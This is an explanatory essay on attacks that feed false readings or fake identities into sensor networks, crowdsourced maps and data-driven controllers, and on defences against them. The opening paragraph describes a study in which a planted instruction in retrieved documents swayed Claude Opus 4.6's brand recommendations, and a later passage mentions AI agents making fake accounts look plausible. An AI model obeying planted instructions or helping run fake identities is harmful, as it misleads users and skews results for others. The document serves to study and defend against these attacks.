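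Training a model to distrust planted instructions can also make it reject whatever those instructions promote. *The Injection Paradox*, a study of recommendations based on retrieved documents rather than stored memory, put a promotional instruction in one of four documents about a brand. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended the brand among its top two in 54% of trials without the instruction and in none of 50 trials with it. The model also became less likely to recommend the brand on the basis of the three unaltered documents. A company that tries to promote itself this way may therefore harm itself, but a competitor could plant the same instruction to remove a rival from the recommendations. It would be safer for the model to ignore the instruction and judge the brand on the remaining evidence.

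## Finding and outweighing sensors that lie

Unlike a rating, a sensor reading measures a quantity that has a true value, so other sensors can reveal a false reading. An operator can reject readings that are inconsistent with each other, or give less weight to sensors that disagree with the rest. Both methods work well against a single faulty sensor, but colluding sensors can defeat them, sometimes even when they are a minority.

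### Readings that fit together

Operators of power grids, water networks and roads cannot measure every quantity they need. They calculate the missing ones from the readings they have and a model of how the quantities are related, which engineers call state estimation. The model is

z = Hx + measurement error

where z is the list of readings, x is the list of true quantities, and the matrix H describes how each reading depends on them. The usual estimate, x̂, minimises the sum of the squared differences between the readings and the values the model predicts:

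x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

The remaining differences, z − Hx̂, are called the residual. If it is larger than ordinary error can explain, the operator looks for a bad sensor.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can get past this check. The attacker chooses any false shift c in the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

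(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate moves by exactly c, but the residual does not change. A stricter limit on the residual would not help, because untampered readings would fail it as often as false ones.

Suppose three thermometers in one room read 19, 20 and 21 degrees. The estimate is their average, 20, and the residuals are −1, 0 and +1. If an attacker adds 5 to all three readings, the estimate rises to 25 but the residuals don't change. If the attacker adds 5 only to the third, raising it to 26, the estimate rises to 21.7 and the residuals become −2.7, −1.7 and +4.3, which stand out.

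In this example the attacker needs every sensor, but in a network a few can be enough. Suppose Mill Street and Bridge Street merge into High Street, and each street has a vehicle counter. The true flows are 300, 200 and 500 vehicles an hour. An attacker who controls the counters on Mill Street and Bridge Street can report 400 and 100. These still add up to the 500 that the High Street counter correctly reports, so the residual is zero. An attacker who controls the counters on Mill Street and High Street can report 400 and 600, which is consistent with the true 200 on Bridge Street.

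If the attacker controlled only the Mill Street counter, the three counts would be 400, 200 and 500, which do not add up. The check would detect this, but all three residuals would have the same size, 33 vehicles an hour, so the operator would know that a counter was wrong but not which one.

More generally, suppose there are m sensors and n unknown quantities. An attacker who controls k sensors needs a nonzero shift c in the quantities that leaves the other m − k readings unchanged. This sets m − k conditions on the n components of c, so such a shift always exists if m − k is less than n. With three counters and two independent flows, controlling any two counters is enough. In a large network, the attacker often needs far fewer sensors than this formula gives, because each quantity affects only the sensors near it, and shifting one quantity requires falsifying only those.

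The attacker must also know H. For roads, H is little more than a street map, but in a power grid it depends on equipment settings that outsiders may not know. An attacker whose H is slightly wrong produces readings that almost fit, and ordinary measurement error may hide the remaining mismatch.

### Protected sensors and physical checks

Protecting one sensor from the attacker limits the possible false shifts, but it is often not enough. If the operator secures only the High Street counter, the attacker can still make the estimate show 100 fewer vehicles an hour on Bridge Street and 100 more on Mill Street. If the operator secures any two of the three counters, the attacker can no longer move the estimate without changing the residual. The protected sensors must be enough to calculate every unknown quantity by themselves, because then any shift c that leaves all their readings unchanged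 must be zero.

The operator therefore needs at least as many protected sensors as unknown quantities, which is expensive in a large network. Protecting only some of them costs less and can still be worthwhile if it covers the quantities where an error would do the most harm. Protection also has to include the sensor's surroundings, since anyone can raise the reading of a tamper-proof thermometer by warming it with a hand.

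An independent physical check compares a sensor's reports with evidence the attacker did not plan for. An operator could compare the Mill Street counter with a traffic camera, or close Bridge Street for ten minutes and see whether its count falls to zero. Such tests work best when they are rare and unannounced, because an attacker who notices the closure can adapt, and closing a street delays real drivers. Limits on how fast a quantity can change are easier to apply, but a boiling frog attack, which shifts the reports gradually, can stay within them.

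### Truth discovery

Many systems have no protected sensors and no detailed model, only a lot of phones or cheap devices that measure the same thing. An operator can then use truth discovery, which estimates the true value and the reliability of each source together, from conflicting reports. The usual method is a loop:

1. Start with an estimate, usually the plain average of the readings.
2. Give each sensor a weight that is higher the closer its reading is to the estimate.
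3. Calculate a new estimate as the weighted average of the readings.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose seven honest thermometers read 20 degrees and three false ones read 50. The first estimate is the plain average, 29, and each sensor's weight is 1 divided by its squared distance from the estimate. The honest sensors are 9 degrees away and the false ones 21, so an honest sensor gets more than five times the weight of a false one. The weighted average is 22.2, and recomputing the weights from that estimate gives 20.1. With further repetition the estimate soon settles at 20, without any information about who owns the sensors.

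### How one colluder can capture the loop

*Secure Data Aggregation Technique for Wireless Sensor Networks in the Presence of Collusion Attacks* (Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack that exploits the starting estimate. In the thermometer example, two of the three colluders still report 50, but the third reports 26.67, the average of the other nine readings. The average of all ten is then also 26.67, so the third colluder matches the starting estimate exactly.

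The third colluder's squared distance is zero, and dividing by zero gives it unlimited weight. A practical program would add a small constant to prevent this. If the constant is 0.01, the third colluder gets a weight of 100, the seven honest sensors together get about 0.16, and the two colluders who report 50 get less than 0.01. The third colluder then has 99.8% of the total weight, so the estimate stays at about 26.7 however often the loop repeats. The two colluders who report 50 lose almost all their influence, but they have already moved the average.

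The attacker can estimate the honest readings without intercepting them, because the colluding thermometers also measure the real temperature. It can then calculate the false value from that estimate, about 20 in this example, and the number of honest sensors. The false value does not have to be exact. The loop also settles on the third colluder's reading if that reading is 25.67 or 27.67, but 23.67 is too far from the starting average, and the loop settles on the honest readings instead.

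If h honest sensors agree and m colluders report a value that is b too high, the last colluder can hold the estimate mb/(h+m) above the truth. In this example, the shift is 2 × 30/9 = 6.67 degrees. The shift is proportional to b, so the operator needs an acceptance region to limit it. If the operator rejected readings above 35, the same attack would raise the estimate by only 3.3 degrees.

Less extreme weights reduce the effect of this attack but let crude lies affect the estimate more. In CRH (Conflict Resolution on Heterogeneous data), one of the most widely used truth discovery methods, a sensor's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of all sensors' total distance to its own distance. With plain rather than squared distances, and a small minimum distance to avoid dividing by zero, the same three colluders raise the estimate only to about 23.0. But three colluders who all report 50, who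 had no effect under the steeper weights, raise it to about 25.2.

Rezvani and colleagues proposed a better starting estimate. Before the loop begins, their method uses a series of readings to estimate each sensor's bias and how much its errors vary, and weights the sensors accordingly. If this starts the loop at 20.5 in the thermometer example, the honest sensors have a combined weight of 28 and the third colluder has 0.03, so the loop returns to 20. Starting from the median, which a later section covers, would also work here.

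The repair takes some computation and needs several readings from each sensor, so it does not suit a phone that reports only once. It also requires most of the sensors to be honest. If a majority collude and their readings agree over time, the honest sensors appear biased.

### Using each source's past record

The loop processes each batch of readings separately, so a phone that sent false readings yesterday carries no penalty today. *RDPP-TD* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds a reputation for each source in mobile crowdsensing, where a platform pays workers to take measurements with their phones. After each task, the platform counts a worker's reading as a success if it was close enough to the final estimate. The worker's reputation is their number of successes divided by the total number of tasks. In the next task, the loop multiplies each worker's CRH weight by their reputation.

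Wu and colleagues tested this method with weather and air-quality records from Chinese cities. They used the records as the true values and simulated the workers and their errors. When the workers did not collude, the method was about as accurate as the median, and its error was a third lower than CRH's.

They then had between 20% and 80% of the workers on each task report similar false values:

- **20% and 40%:** The new method was 62.5% more accurate than CRH. The paper reports the same gain for the mean, but ranks the mean last in the next few lines, so it presumably intended the median.
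- **60%:** Every method became less accurate, but the new one changed the least.
- **80%:** The new method was 90.5% more accurate than CRH. The errors of CRH, the median and the mean were so large that Wu and colleagues judged that all three had failed.

The results with 60% and 80% colluders depend on the colluders having poor reputations. When Wu and colleagues raised those reputations from 0.2 to 0.5, the quality of the estimate (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.98 to 0.91 with 40% colluders, and from 0.82 to 0.41 with 80%. A quality of 0.82 corresponds to an error of roughly 10% to 16% of the estimate, and 0.41 to roughly 37% to 58%, depending on how sensitive they made the quality scale.

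A rough calculation explains this drop. Suppose honest workers each have a reputation of 0.9. Eight colluders with a reputation of 0.2 each have a total of 1.6, less than the 1.8 of two honest workers. If the colluders' reputation rises to 0.5, their total is 4.0 and they outweigh the honest workers. With four colluders at 0.5 and six honest workers, the totals are 2.0 and 5.4, so a better reputation helps the colluders much less.

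Attackers can get a good reputation by reporting honestly for a while. Their reputation then falls slowly when they start lying, because the formula never discounts old successes. A worker with 90 successes in 100 tasks has a reputation of 0.9. After 100 more tasks in which the platform recognises every reading as false, it is still 0.45. Giving recent tasks more weight would make reputations fall faster, but honest workers would also lose more reputation after a temporary fault.

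Wu and colleagues also let the platform exclude workers whose reputation is below a threshold. This kept quality above 0.9 even when 80% of workers colluded. However, the colluders in this test apparently had reputations of no more than 0.5, so the highest threshold, 0.5, would have removed almost all of them. An attacker who had earned a reputation of 0.9 would pass. The threshold also shuts out honest newcomers unless the platform gives them another way to prove themselves.

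### Why a colluding majority needs outside evidence

Suppose six of ten sensors report 50 degrees, four report 20, and the operator knows nothing else. The true temperature could be 20, with the six colluding, or 50, with the four colluding. The reports are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one. A rule that chose 20 would defeat six colluding sensors, but it would also let four colluding sensors override six honest ones.

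More reports from the same sensors do not solve the problem if the colluders lie consistently from the start. In truth discovery with reputations, the first estimates would be close to the colluders' readings, so those readings would count as successes and the honest workers would lose reputation. The method of Wu and colleagues can overcome a colluding majority only because it starts with reputations that already separate honest from malicious workers. Those reputations have to come from earlier tasks in which honest workers outnumbered colluders, or from a check outside the system.

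Evidence of the true value could come from one protected sensor, from trusted participants who take the same measurement, or from a result that becomes known later, such as whether a forecast flood occurred. Colluders may be detectable because their readings agree too closely, since honest sensors have small independent errors. But an attacker can easily add similar errors to the false readings.

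An operator should therefore treat results against 60% or 80% colluders as a test of the outside evidence. The share of colluders can also change quickly, because a single attacker can turn a minority into a majority by registering fake devices. The next section covers this attack.

### When poisoned readings tune a controller

A false temperature reading can mislead people who see it on a map, and in a heating system it can also change how the system acts. Engineers increasingly use recorded data to tune controllers, the programs that decide how far to open a valve or how fast to run a motor. They then don't have to build a detailed mathematical model of the equipment, but poisoned records can change the controller itself.

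Suppose a heating and cooling system adjusts a room's temperature once a minute. One unit of heating warms the room by g degrees, and the controller applies k units of heating or cooling to correct each degree of error. The error is therefore multiplied by 1 − gk each minute. The engineer estimates g from past records and sets k to 0.8 divided by that estimate. If the true and estimated g are both 1, the controller removes 80% of the error each minute.

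Now suppose an attacker alters only the records, shrinking the recorded temperature changes so that g appears to be 0.35. The engineer sets k to 2.29, and each minute the error becomes −1.29 times its previous value. The process is now unstable. The room swings between too hot and too cold, and an error of 1 degree grows to more than 12 degrees in ten minutes, unless the equipment reaches its limits first.

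The controller becomes unstable when gk exceeds 2. To destabilize it, the attacker must make g look at least 60% too small if k = 0.8/g, but only 20% too small if k = 1.6/g. The lower setting therefore gives some protection against false data, but makes the controller respond more slowly.

*Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) studies such attacks on real methods for tuning controllers. One method, Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning, starts from recorded inputs u, such as valve positions, and outputs y, such as temperatures. The engineer specifies how the system should respond and calculates the errors that an ideal controller would have seen when the system produced y. The method then solves a least-squares problem, u ≈ Φθ, to find the controller parameters θ that best reproduce the recorded inputs from those errors. The matrix Φ depends on the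 outputs.

Fitting the controller's parameters has the same form as state estimation, with the recorded inputs u in place of the readings and Φ in place of H. An attacker who adds Φc to u therefore moves the parameters by exactly c without worsening the fit, so a good fit is no evidence that the controller is safe. Russo and Proutiere proved that an attacker who can alter the inputs enough can set the parameters to any values.

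One way to find subtler attacks is to solve two nested problems. In the inner problem, the engineer looks for the best controller for the poisoned data. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for small changes to the data that make this controller perform as badly as possible on the true data. The attacker knows the tuning method and can read and change the records, but has no model of the equipment. In simulations, small, well-chosen changes considerably worsened performance and could make the system unstable.

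They also give an upper limit on how far an attack can move the parameters:

change in θ ≤ γ√n × (‖y‖δᵤ + ‖u‖δᵧ)

Here n is the number of parameters, ‖y‖ and ‖u‖ are the overall sizes of the recorded signals, and δᵤ and δᵧ are the limits on the size of changes to inputs and outputs. The factor γ is smaller when the recorded data contain more varied behaviour.

This limit is valid when the attacker changes only the inputs, but it can fail when the attacker changes the outputs. For example, a controller might have one parameter, equal to the input divided by the output, and a single record in which both are 1. Changing the recorded output to 0.5 raises the parameter from 1 to 2, a change of 1, but with γ equal to 1 the formula allows a change of only 0.5. The limit is therefore not a valid certificate for a system whose sensors an attacker can reach.

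The formula suggests that more varied test data makes the controller harder for an attacker to change, but in the experiments such data sometimes helped attacks destabilise it. Varied data helps engineers tune a controller, but there is no good reason to rely on it as a defence.

### False readings during operation

Russo and Proutiere's methods tune a controller once from a batch of records. Data-driven predictive control, a version of the model predictive control described earlier, instead makes each new plan from stored data and the latest readings. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, attacked the latest readings, which operators have less time to check than stored data.

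The attacker calculates how the plan would respond to a small change in each reading, then combines these changes, up to a set total size, to push the plan as far as possible towards a chosen result. In simulations of a row of connected masses and a small four-rotor drone, this caused errors about ten times as large as random changes did. Testing a controller with random noise can therefore greatly underestimate the errors an attacker could cause.

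The attacker in these simulations knew all the controller's settings, so the results are closer to a worst case. The attack falls between poisoning and evasion. It does not change the stored data, and the false readings stop affecting new plans once newer readings replace them. By then a drone may already have hit something, but the operator does not have to repair a corrupted model. If the system adds its recent readings to the stored data, the effect can last much longer.

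### Learned world models

Some robots plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action. The robot tries many sequences of actions in the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. Developers may train the model on a large general data set and then update it regularly with records from the robot's own surroundings.

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, describe an attack on these updates called SWAAP. Each record contains a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. The attacker can change only the next situation, and only in a limited fraction of the records. The attack has two stages:

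1. It searches for a harmful world model that leads the robot to plan badly but whose predictions stay close to the truth.
2. It selects the records that disagree most with this harmful model and changes them so that ordinary training moves the robot's model towards it. It keeps the changes close to the size of the errors that the clean model already makes.

Small errors can do a lot of harm because a plan uses many predictions in a row. If each predicted step is 1 cm too far to the left, a plan of 50 steps ends half a metre off. Random errors of 1 cm would typically add up to only about 7 cm.

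Hu and colleagues tested SWAAP on two kinds of world model in simulated movement and robot-arm tasks. They report large drops in performance after poisoning a small fraction of the records. They tried three kinds of defence: rejecting records that differ too much from a prediction, adding up small differences over time, and training repeatedly on the records that fit best. None stopped the attack. The defences were not designed against SWAAP, so this result does not rule out better ones.

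An attacker outside the system would have a harder task. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the model's structure, starting parameters and training method, and changed the model's compressed internal description of each situation, not the camera images or sensor readings behind it. Hu and colleagues give some early evidence that the attack can work through raw data and with less knowledge. Still, the main results best describe an attacker who can write to the robot's stored training records.

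One simple check is whether the next situation in each record matches the starting situation in the following record. This would catch an attacker who changed only the next situation, but Hu and colleagues also describe a version of SWAAP that changes both values.

An operator can make such attacks harder by having each robot sign its records as it creates them, and by testing every updated model on trusted recordings. Fixed limits on speed, force or temperature add protection if they run separately from the learned controller and use different sensors. They can prevent the worst physical damage even when the operator misses the poisoning, but they also block some useful fast movements.

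### What cryptography can and cannot do

Signatures and encryption protect a reading only after the sensor has produced it. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) distinguishes attacks on the observations, the sensors and the reports. The following table applies these categories to a thermometer that signs its readings.

| What the attacker changes | Example | Does a signature help? |
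|---|---|---|
| The observation | Someone puts a heater next to the thermometer | No, the signed reading is correct for that spot but misleading for the room |
| The sensor | The owner changes its software | No, if the altered software can still use the signing key |
| The report | Someone alters the message on its way to the server | Yes, the signature no longer matches |

Yu and colleagues make the same point about controllers, where encrypting the readings does not stop an attacker from changing the sensor's physical surroundings. A secure chip that holds the signing key and checks the software makes the device harder to alter, but it does not detect a change in those surroundings, such as a heater.

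More elaborate protocols also protect the step that combines the readings. *CRSF* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents one for sensors whose readings must stay private. Four servers combine encrypted readings without seeing them, and only the client who requested the result can read it. The protocol tolerates one malicious server, even one that colludes with malicious sensors.

Their main improvement is in how the protocol decides which readings count. In an earlier protocol, a single server decided which sensors had sent a valid submission and replaced the other sensors' readings with the highest possible value. Suppose two of nine sensors send false readings, and the method for combining readings works only if fewer than a third are false. A dishonest server could exclude one honest sensor, and the replacement value would be a third false reading, which is one too many for the method.

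In CRSF, three servers use signed statements from all three to decide whether to accept each sensor's submission. They must accept it if two of them received the same valid submission. At most one server is dishonest, so at least two statements come from honest servers, and a dishonest server cannot exclude an honest sensor whose submission arrived on time.

This protection takes some extra time and data. For the largest groups tested, with 211 to 261 sensors, combining one set of readings took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds and about 12 to 15 megabytes of traffic. The earlier single-server protocol was faster. Yin and colleagues ran the servers in one data centre, simulated the sensors and did not count the preparation before each run, so a real deployment over wireless links would probably be slower.

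CRSF checks that each submission has the right form, but not that the temperature in it is true, so a false reading from a sensor that follows the protocol enters the calculation like any other. Only the method that combines the readings protects against false ones, and it requires that fewer than a third or fewer than half of the sensors, depending on the method, send false readings or fail. The experiments with faults did not test false readings, because the faulty sensors sent nothing.

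Privacy protections can make false readings harder to find. When no server can see individual readings, an operator cannot search them for suspicious patterns or compare one sensor with its neighbours after an incident. Designers have to build these checks into the encrypted calculation beforehand, which slows the calculation and makes the checks harder to change when attackers adapt.

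## Stopping one attacker from posing as many devices

Most of the defences described so far assume that an attacker controls only a small share of the sources. The operator cares how many independent people are behind those sources, but a median counts devices and a limit of five ratings per account counts accounts. Suppose 95 honest phones and 5 false ones report from a street. If the attacker uses a script to register another 95 phones, the attacker's share rises from 5% to 51%, which is enough to control the result of any rule that trusts the majority.

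To control a share ν of all sources when h of them are honest, an attacker needs hν/(1−ν) identities. A defence against Sybil attacks has to make that many identities hard to obtain.

### Why identities need an authority or a cost

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) considered computers that interact only by exchanging messages. A computer receiving these messages cannot directly tell whether two identities belong to different machines. Without a trusted authority to confirm that they do, it can test every identity itself or accept those that other identities vouch for. A useful test requires something that one machine could not do for two identities at once, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit or storing two large files.

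Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest device can pass for ρ devices. If a cheap phone needs ten seconds for a puzzle and the attacker's server needs a hundredth of a second, the server can pass for 1,000 phones.
- Unless the tester examines all identities at the same time, one machine can pass the test for one identity after another, without limit.
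- If q accepted identities are enough to vouch for a new one, an attacker who gets q identities accepted can add as many more as they like.
- If honest machines test newcomers at different times, even the weakest device can obtain several identities. With 1,000 testers and q = 10, it can obtain 100.

Douceur concluded that no large system could realistically meet the conditions for reliably testing whether identities are distinct, so such a system needs a central authority to vouch for them. His argument still leaves room for a weaker aim, which is to make each identity tie up real resources so that an attacker can maintain only a limited number. Repeated tests work better than a single test at registration. In Douceur's storage test, for example, the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored file, so the attacker can't free the space for another identity.

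Some systems rely on an authority without acknowledging it. A service that identifies devices by their network addresses depends on whoever allocates them, and Douceur warned that an unrelated change in the allocation rules could remove the protection. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers by the solution they offered and found that about half either proposed certification or offered no solution. The company behind a traffic map already issues every account, but it is a useful authority only if it has evidence of who uses each one.

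### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

A video that became famous in February 2020 shows the Berlin artist Simon Weckert pulling a handcart of phones through the city while Google Maps displays a traffic jam on the empty streets around him. Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) reports that he used 99 phones, each with its own Google account and SIM card. He couldn't afford to buy them, so he borrowed some from friends and rented others for the day. Planning took more than a year, mostly because he had to find enough phones. Other people later repeated the trick, in one case with only 20.

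9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* at first warned that the video might be fake. A Google spokesperson then told the site that Maps normally treats many devices in one place as a sign of a jam. The company's statement joked that it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but had not "quite cracked traveling by wagon". Google declined to comment when Inverse asked whether it would change Maps as a result.

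In an interview summarised by 9to5Google, Weckert said that the phones had no effect when he stood still, and that he often had to pull the cart up and down the same street before a jam appeared. He also said that the street went back to normal on the map when another vehicle using Maps drove past. If he was right about the cause, Maps gave more weight to data from that one vehicle than to data from his 99 phones.

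Giving that driver so much weight makes physical sense, because many things can make a phone move slowly on a clear road, but a car can't drive at full speed through a real jam. The same rule would let an attacker with one fast phone hide a real jam, and a motorcycle weaving between stationary cars could hide one by accident. Telling cars from motorcycles helps with this problem too. However, the only evidence for how Google weighted the reports is Weckert's own observation, which was not a controlled test.

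### A thousand vehicles on one server

Weckert needed a real phone for every vehicle he faked. *FIRST* (Restuccia, Ferraro and colleagues, 2017) reports that in March 2014, students at the Technion in Israel faked a traffic jam on the navigation app Waze without real phones, and that the jam lasted for hours. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) concluded that such an attack needs few resources and that many attackers could carry it out.

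Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, greatly increased the scale. They first fed invented GPS positions to emulators, programs that imitate a complete phone, but a laptop could run only ten at a time. They then placed a proxy between the Waze app and its server, decrypted the traffic and learned which messages the app sends. Short Python scripts that sent the same messages could replace the emulators. One modest server ran 1,000 simulated vehicles this way, using 2% of its processor capacity.

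An attacker could use a script to register 1,000 Waze accounts a day. The latest version of the app required verification by text message, but Waze still accepted registrations through older versions that did not. An operator who adds an identity check therefore also has to stop accepting registrations from versions without it.

On an empty highway in rural Texas, the group ran 1,000 simulated vehicles in a loop at 15 mph for an hour. Waze showed a jam after five minutes and kept it on the map until the test ended, although every vehicle used the same network address. When nobody else was on a road, a single slow vehicle was enough to create a false jam. False accidents reported to Waze also appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later, but false congestion did not.

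Wang and colleagues also worked out how Waze combined conflicting speeds, by sending groups of slow and fast vehicles past the same point. Waze gave the larger group extra weight. By their formula, an attacker with a share ν of the vehicles moves the displayed speed by

ν² of the gap between the true and false speeds, if ν is below one half

1 − (1−ν)² of the gap, if ν is above one half

Suppose 30 honest phones on Mill Street report 50 km/h and the attacker's phones report 10 km/h. With 20 false phones, the attacker controls 40% of the phones and the displayed speed falls only to 43.6 km/h. With 45, the attacker controls 60% and the speed falls to 16.4 km/h. A rule like this protects a street better than a plain average while the false phones are in the minority, but worse once they are the majority.

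To avoid harming real drivers, the group tested only on deserted roads, usually between 3 and 5 a.m., and used its own vehicles to play the honest drivers. The study therefore shows that Waze accepted 1,000 scripted vehicles at the time, but it does not show that they could have sustained a fake jam on a busy street in the daytime without anyone noticing.

The researchers reached the Waze team through a contact at Google. In April 2016 an update made the app report positions only while the user was driving, and hid the start and end of each trip. These changes made it harder to track users, another attack in the study, but did not stop false reports. Waze described the changes in its documentation as a way to save energy.

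Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020) used Weckert's cart as the starting point for a study of what they called road traffic poisoning. *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025) also examines the problem.

### Using physical meetings as evidence

A script can invent a GPS position, but it cannot pick up a radio signal from a car next to it. Wang and colleagues proposed a defence based on this difference:

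1. The server tells one phone to broadcast a Wi-Fi network with a random name.
2. A second phone that claims to be nearby must send that name back to the server.
3. If the name is right, the server records a meeting between the two accounts.
4. Over months, these records form a graph in which each account is a point and each meeting adds weight to the line between two points.

In highway tests at about 65 mph, the second phone read the name 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time when they were more than 140 metres apart.

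Fake vehicles can record any number of meetings with one another, but they connect to honest drivers only through the attacker's real phones. The server uses an algorithm called SybilRank to look for this bottleneck in the network of connections. The algorithm starts from a few trusted points, such as the Wi-Fi in known cafés, and calculates where short random walks along these connections would end. Few walks cross the bottleneck, so fake vehicles get low scores.

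The group tested the graph only in simulation, with 10,000 honest drivers and 1,000 fake ones. When the fakes were all connected through one real phone, a fake ranked below an honest driver more than 98% of the time, even after that phone had recorded 50,000 meetings. The attacker needed at least 500 phones on the road to make the ranking no better than chance.

Small groups of fakes were harder to find. With 20 fakes, the figure fell to 90%, so about 1,000 of the 10,000 honest drivers looked more suspicious than a typical fake. An attacker may need no more than 20 to control a back street. The simulated drivers also met at random according to a standard model of human contact, and Wang and colleagues did not expect their exact figures to hold in a real city.

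The Wi-Fi test also has a weakness that makes the figure of 500 phones look optimistic. One real phone in traffic can pick up the random name and send it over the internet to whichever fake account the server is testing. A Wi-Fi scan takes a second or two, so the delay would not stand out. The graph would still force the attacker to spend time on the road meeting many honest drivers, but the attacker could use a single phone to share those meetings among hundreds of accounts.

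### What each defence costs

The following table compares five ways to limit how many identities one attacker can use. In device attestation, a secure chip in the phone signs a statement that the genuine app is running on unaltered software.

| Defence | Cost to an attacker | Cost to honest users | How real devices or paid people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device attestation | A genuine phone for each identity | Shuts out people with old or modified phones | Rent phones, or pay owners to run the app |
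| Phone or payment verification | A number or card for each account | Less privacy, and no access for people without a card | Buy SIM cards, or pay people to verify accounts |
| Proof of location | A device at the right place and time | Special hardware, and a more precise record of movements | Carry phones there, or pay local drivers |
| Graph of encounters | Repeated meetings with honest users | Some battery use, a record of who met whom, and low scores for newcomers and rural drivers | Drive through traffic with real phones, or recruit established users |
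| Detection of reports that are too alike | Work to make each identity behave differently | False alarms for people who travel together | Spread the devices out, or let paid people move naturally |

Weckert's phones would have passed most of these checks. They were genuine, had working SIM cards and were on the street they reported from. The accounts borrowed from friends may have had years of normal use. A similarity check should have flagged 99 phones within arm's reach of one another, all moving at walking pace, but 50 passengers on a slow bus would look much the same. Counting such a cluster as one vehicle would handle both cases without treating anyone as an attacker.

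Attestation would have stopped Wang and colleagues' scripts, which did not run on phones. But attestation protects only the app, not the signals the phone receives. Raponi and colleagues list software-defined radios among the technologies that made road traffic poisoning possible. These radios can imitate satellite signals, making an unaltered phone report the wrong location. Restuccia and colleagues add that a secure chip can authenticate sensor readings but not information the user types, such as an accident report.

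Phone number verification is easier to get around because, as Wang and colleagues point out, some services supply disposable numbers. They also considered checking whether a driver's network address belongs to a mobile carrier, but an attacker can pass that check by sending all the traffic through an ordinary mobile data plan.

Strong proof of a device's location requires equipment at that location, such as a phone mast or Wi-Fi transmitter, to confirm that the device is near. Wang and colleagues rejected this for a whole map because it would require refitting masts or installing new equipment over huge areas. It could still make sense at a few sites where false reports would do the most harm, such as a tunnel or a border crossing.

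Researchers working on cars that exchange warnings by radio use similarity checks in two ways. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) compares trajectories, because invented vehicles tend to follow paths similar to that of the attacker's own car. Honest cars on the same route also have similar paths, so this method produces false alarms where traffic is heaviest. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) covers faked congestion among other attacks and notes that all of an attacker's invented vehicles transmit from one radio chip. A nearby receiver may be able to detect the shared chip, but a map server that gets its reports over the internet cannot.

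AI agents could make similarity checks less effective by giving each fake account its own routine, writing style and plausible activity history. They would not give the attacker a second phone, SIM card or physical presence, so defences that depend on physical things should weaken less.

An operator can compare these options by the cost of one attack. Suppose an attacker needs 45 identities to control Mill Street and uses them once a day until the operator finds them after 30 days. If each identity costs €2, each attack costs €3. If each identity needs a €50 phone, each attack costs €75. Finding the fakes in three days instead of 30 would raise either cost tenfold, so faster detection can be worth as much as a stricter check at registration, and it excludes fewer honest people. These prices are illustrative, so an operator should use current ones and allow for attackers who borrow or rent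 phones, as Weckert mostly did.

### Reputation and the on-off attack

A reputation system gives a new fake account little weight, but an attacker can earn a good record first, as the previous section described. In an on-off attack, the attacker sends false reports from an account, switches to honest ones before its reputation falls too far, and repeats the cycle. The honest part takes little effort because the attacker can report things everyone already knows.

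Giving recent tasks more weight in a reputation score would penalize false reports sooner, but it would also let an attacker rebuild the score faster. An attacker with many accounts can avoid the penalty by abandoning each account after the attack. A better system would limit how much damage a source with a good reputation can do.

### The influence limiter

In *The Influence Limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) designed a way to limit each account's influence on a recommender. An account's influence starts close to zero, grows when its reports improve the system's predictions, and shrinks when its reports make the predictions worse.

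Suppose a map predicts the chance that a street will be jammed at 8 o'clock. The prediction stands at 0.3, and taking an account's new report at face value would raise it to 0.8. If the account has an influence of 0.1, the prediction moves only a tenth of the way, to 0.35. Once the true outcome is known, the system compares the squared error of the old prediction with that of the full proposal, and changes the influence by

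influence × (squared error of old prediction − squared error of full proposal)

If the street was jammed, the old prediction had an error of 0.7² = 0.49 and the proposal 0.2² = 0.04. The influence rises by 0.1 × 0.45, to 0.145. If the street was clear, the errors were 0.09 and 0.64, and the influence falls by 0.1 × 0.55, to 0.045. (An account with an influence above 1 moves the prediction all the way, and the formula then uses 1.)

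In the second case, the false report changed the real prediction from 0.3 to 0.35, which increased its squared error by 0.0325, but the account lost 0.055 of influence. Squared error is a convex function, so moving a prediction part of the way towards a worse one does at most a proportional part of the harm. An account therefore always loses at least as much influence as the damage it does, and never gains more than the improvement it makes. Influence cannot fall below zero, because the squared error of a probability never exceeds 1.

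An account's harmful reports can therefore outweigh its helpful ones by at most its starting influence. This limit also holds for the on-off attack, because the influence an attacker gains by improving predictions allows at most an equal amount of later damage. If 1,000 fake accounts each start with an influence of 0.001, their total net damage is at most 1, equivalent to one completely wrong prediction.

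This limit still grows with the number of accounts. An operator could prevent this by setting the starting influence of the kth registered account to 1/(k(k+1)). These amounts never add up to more than 1, so the limit would hold for any number of fake accounts.

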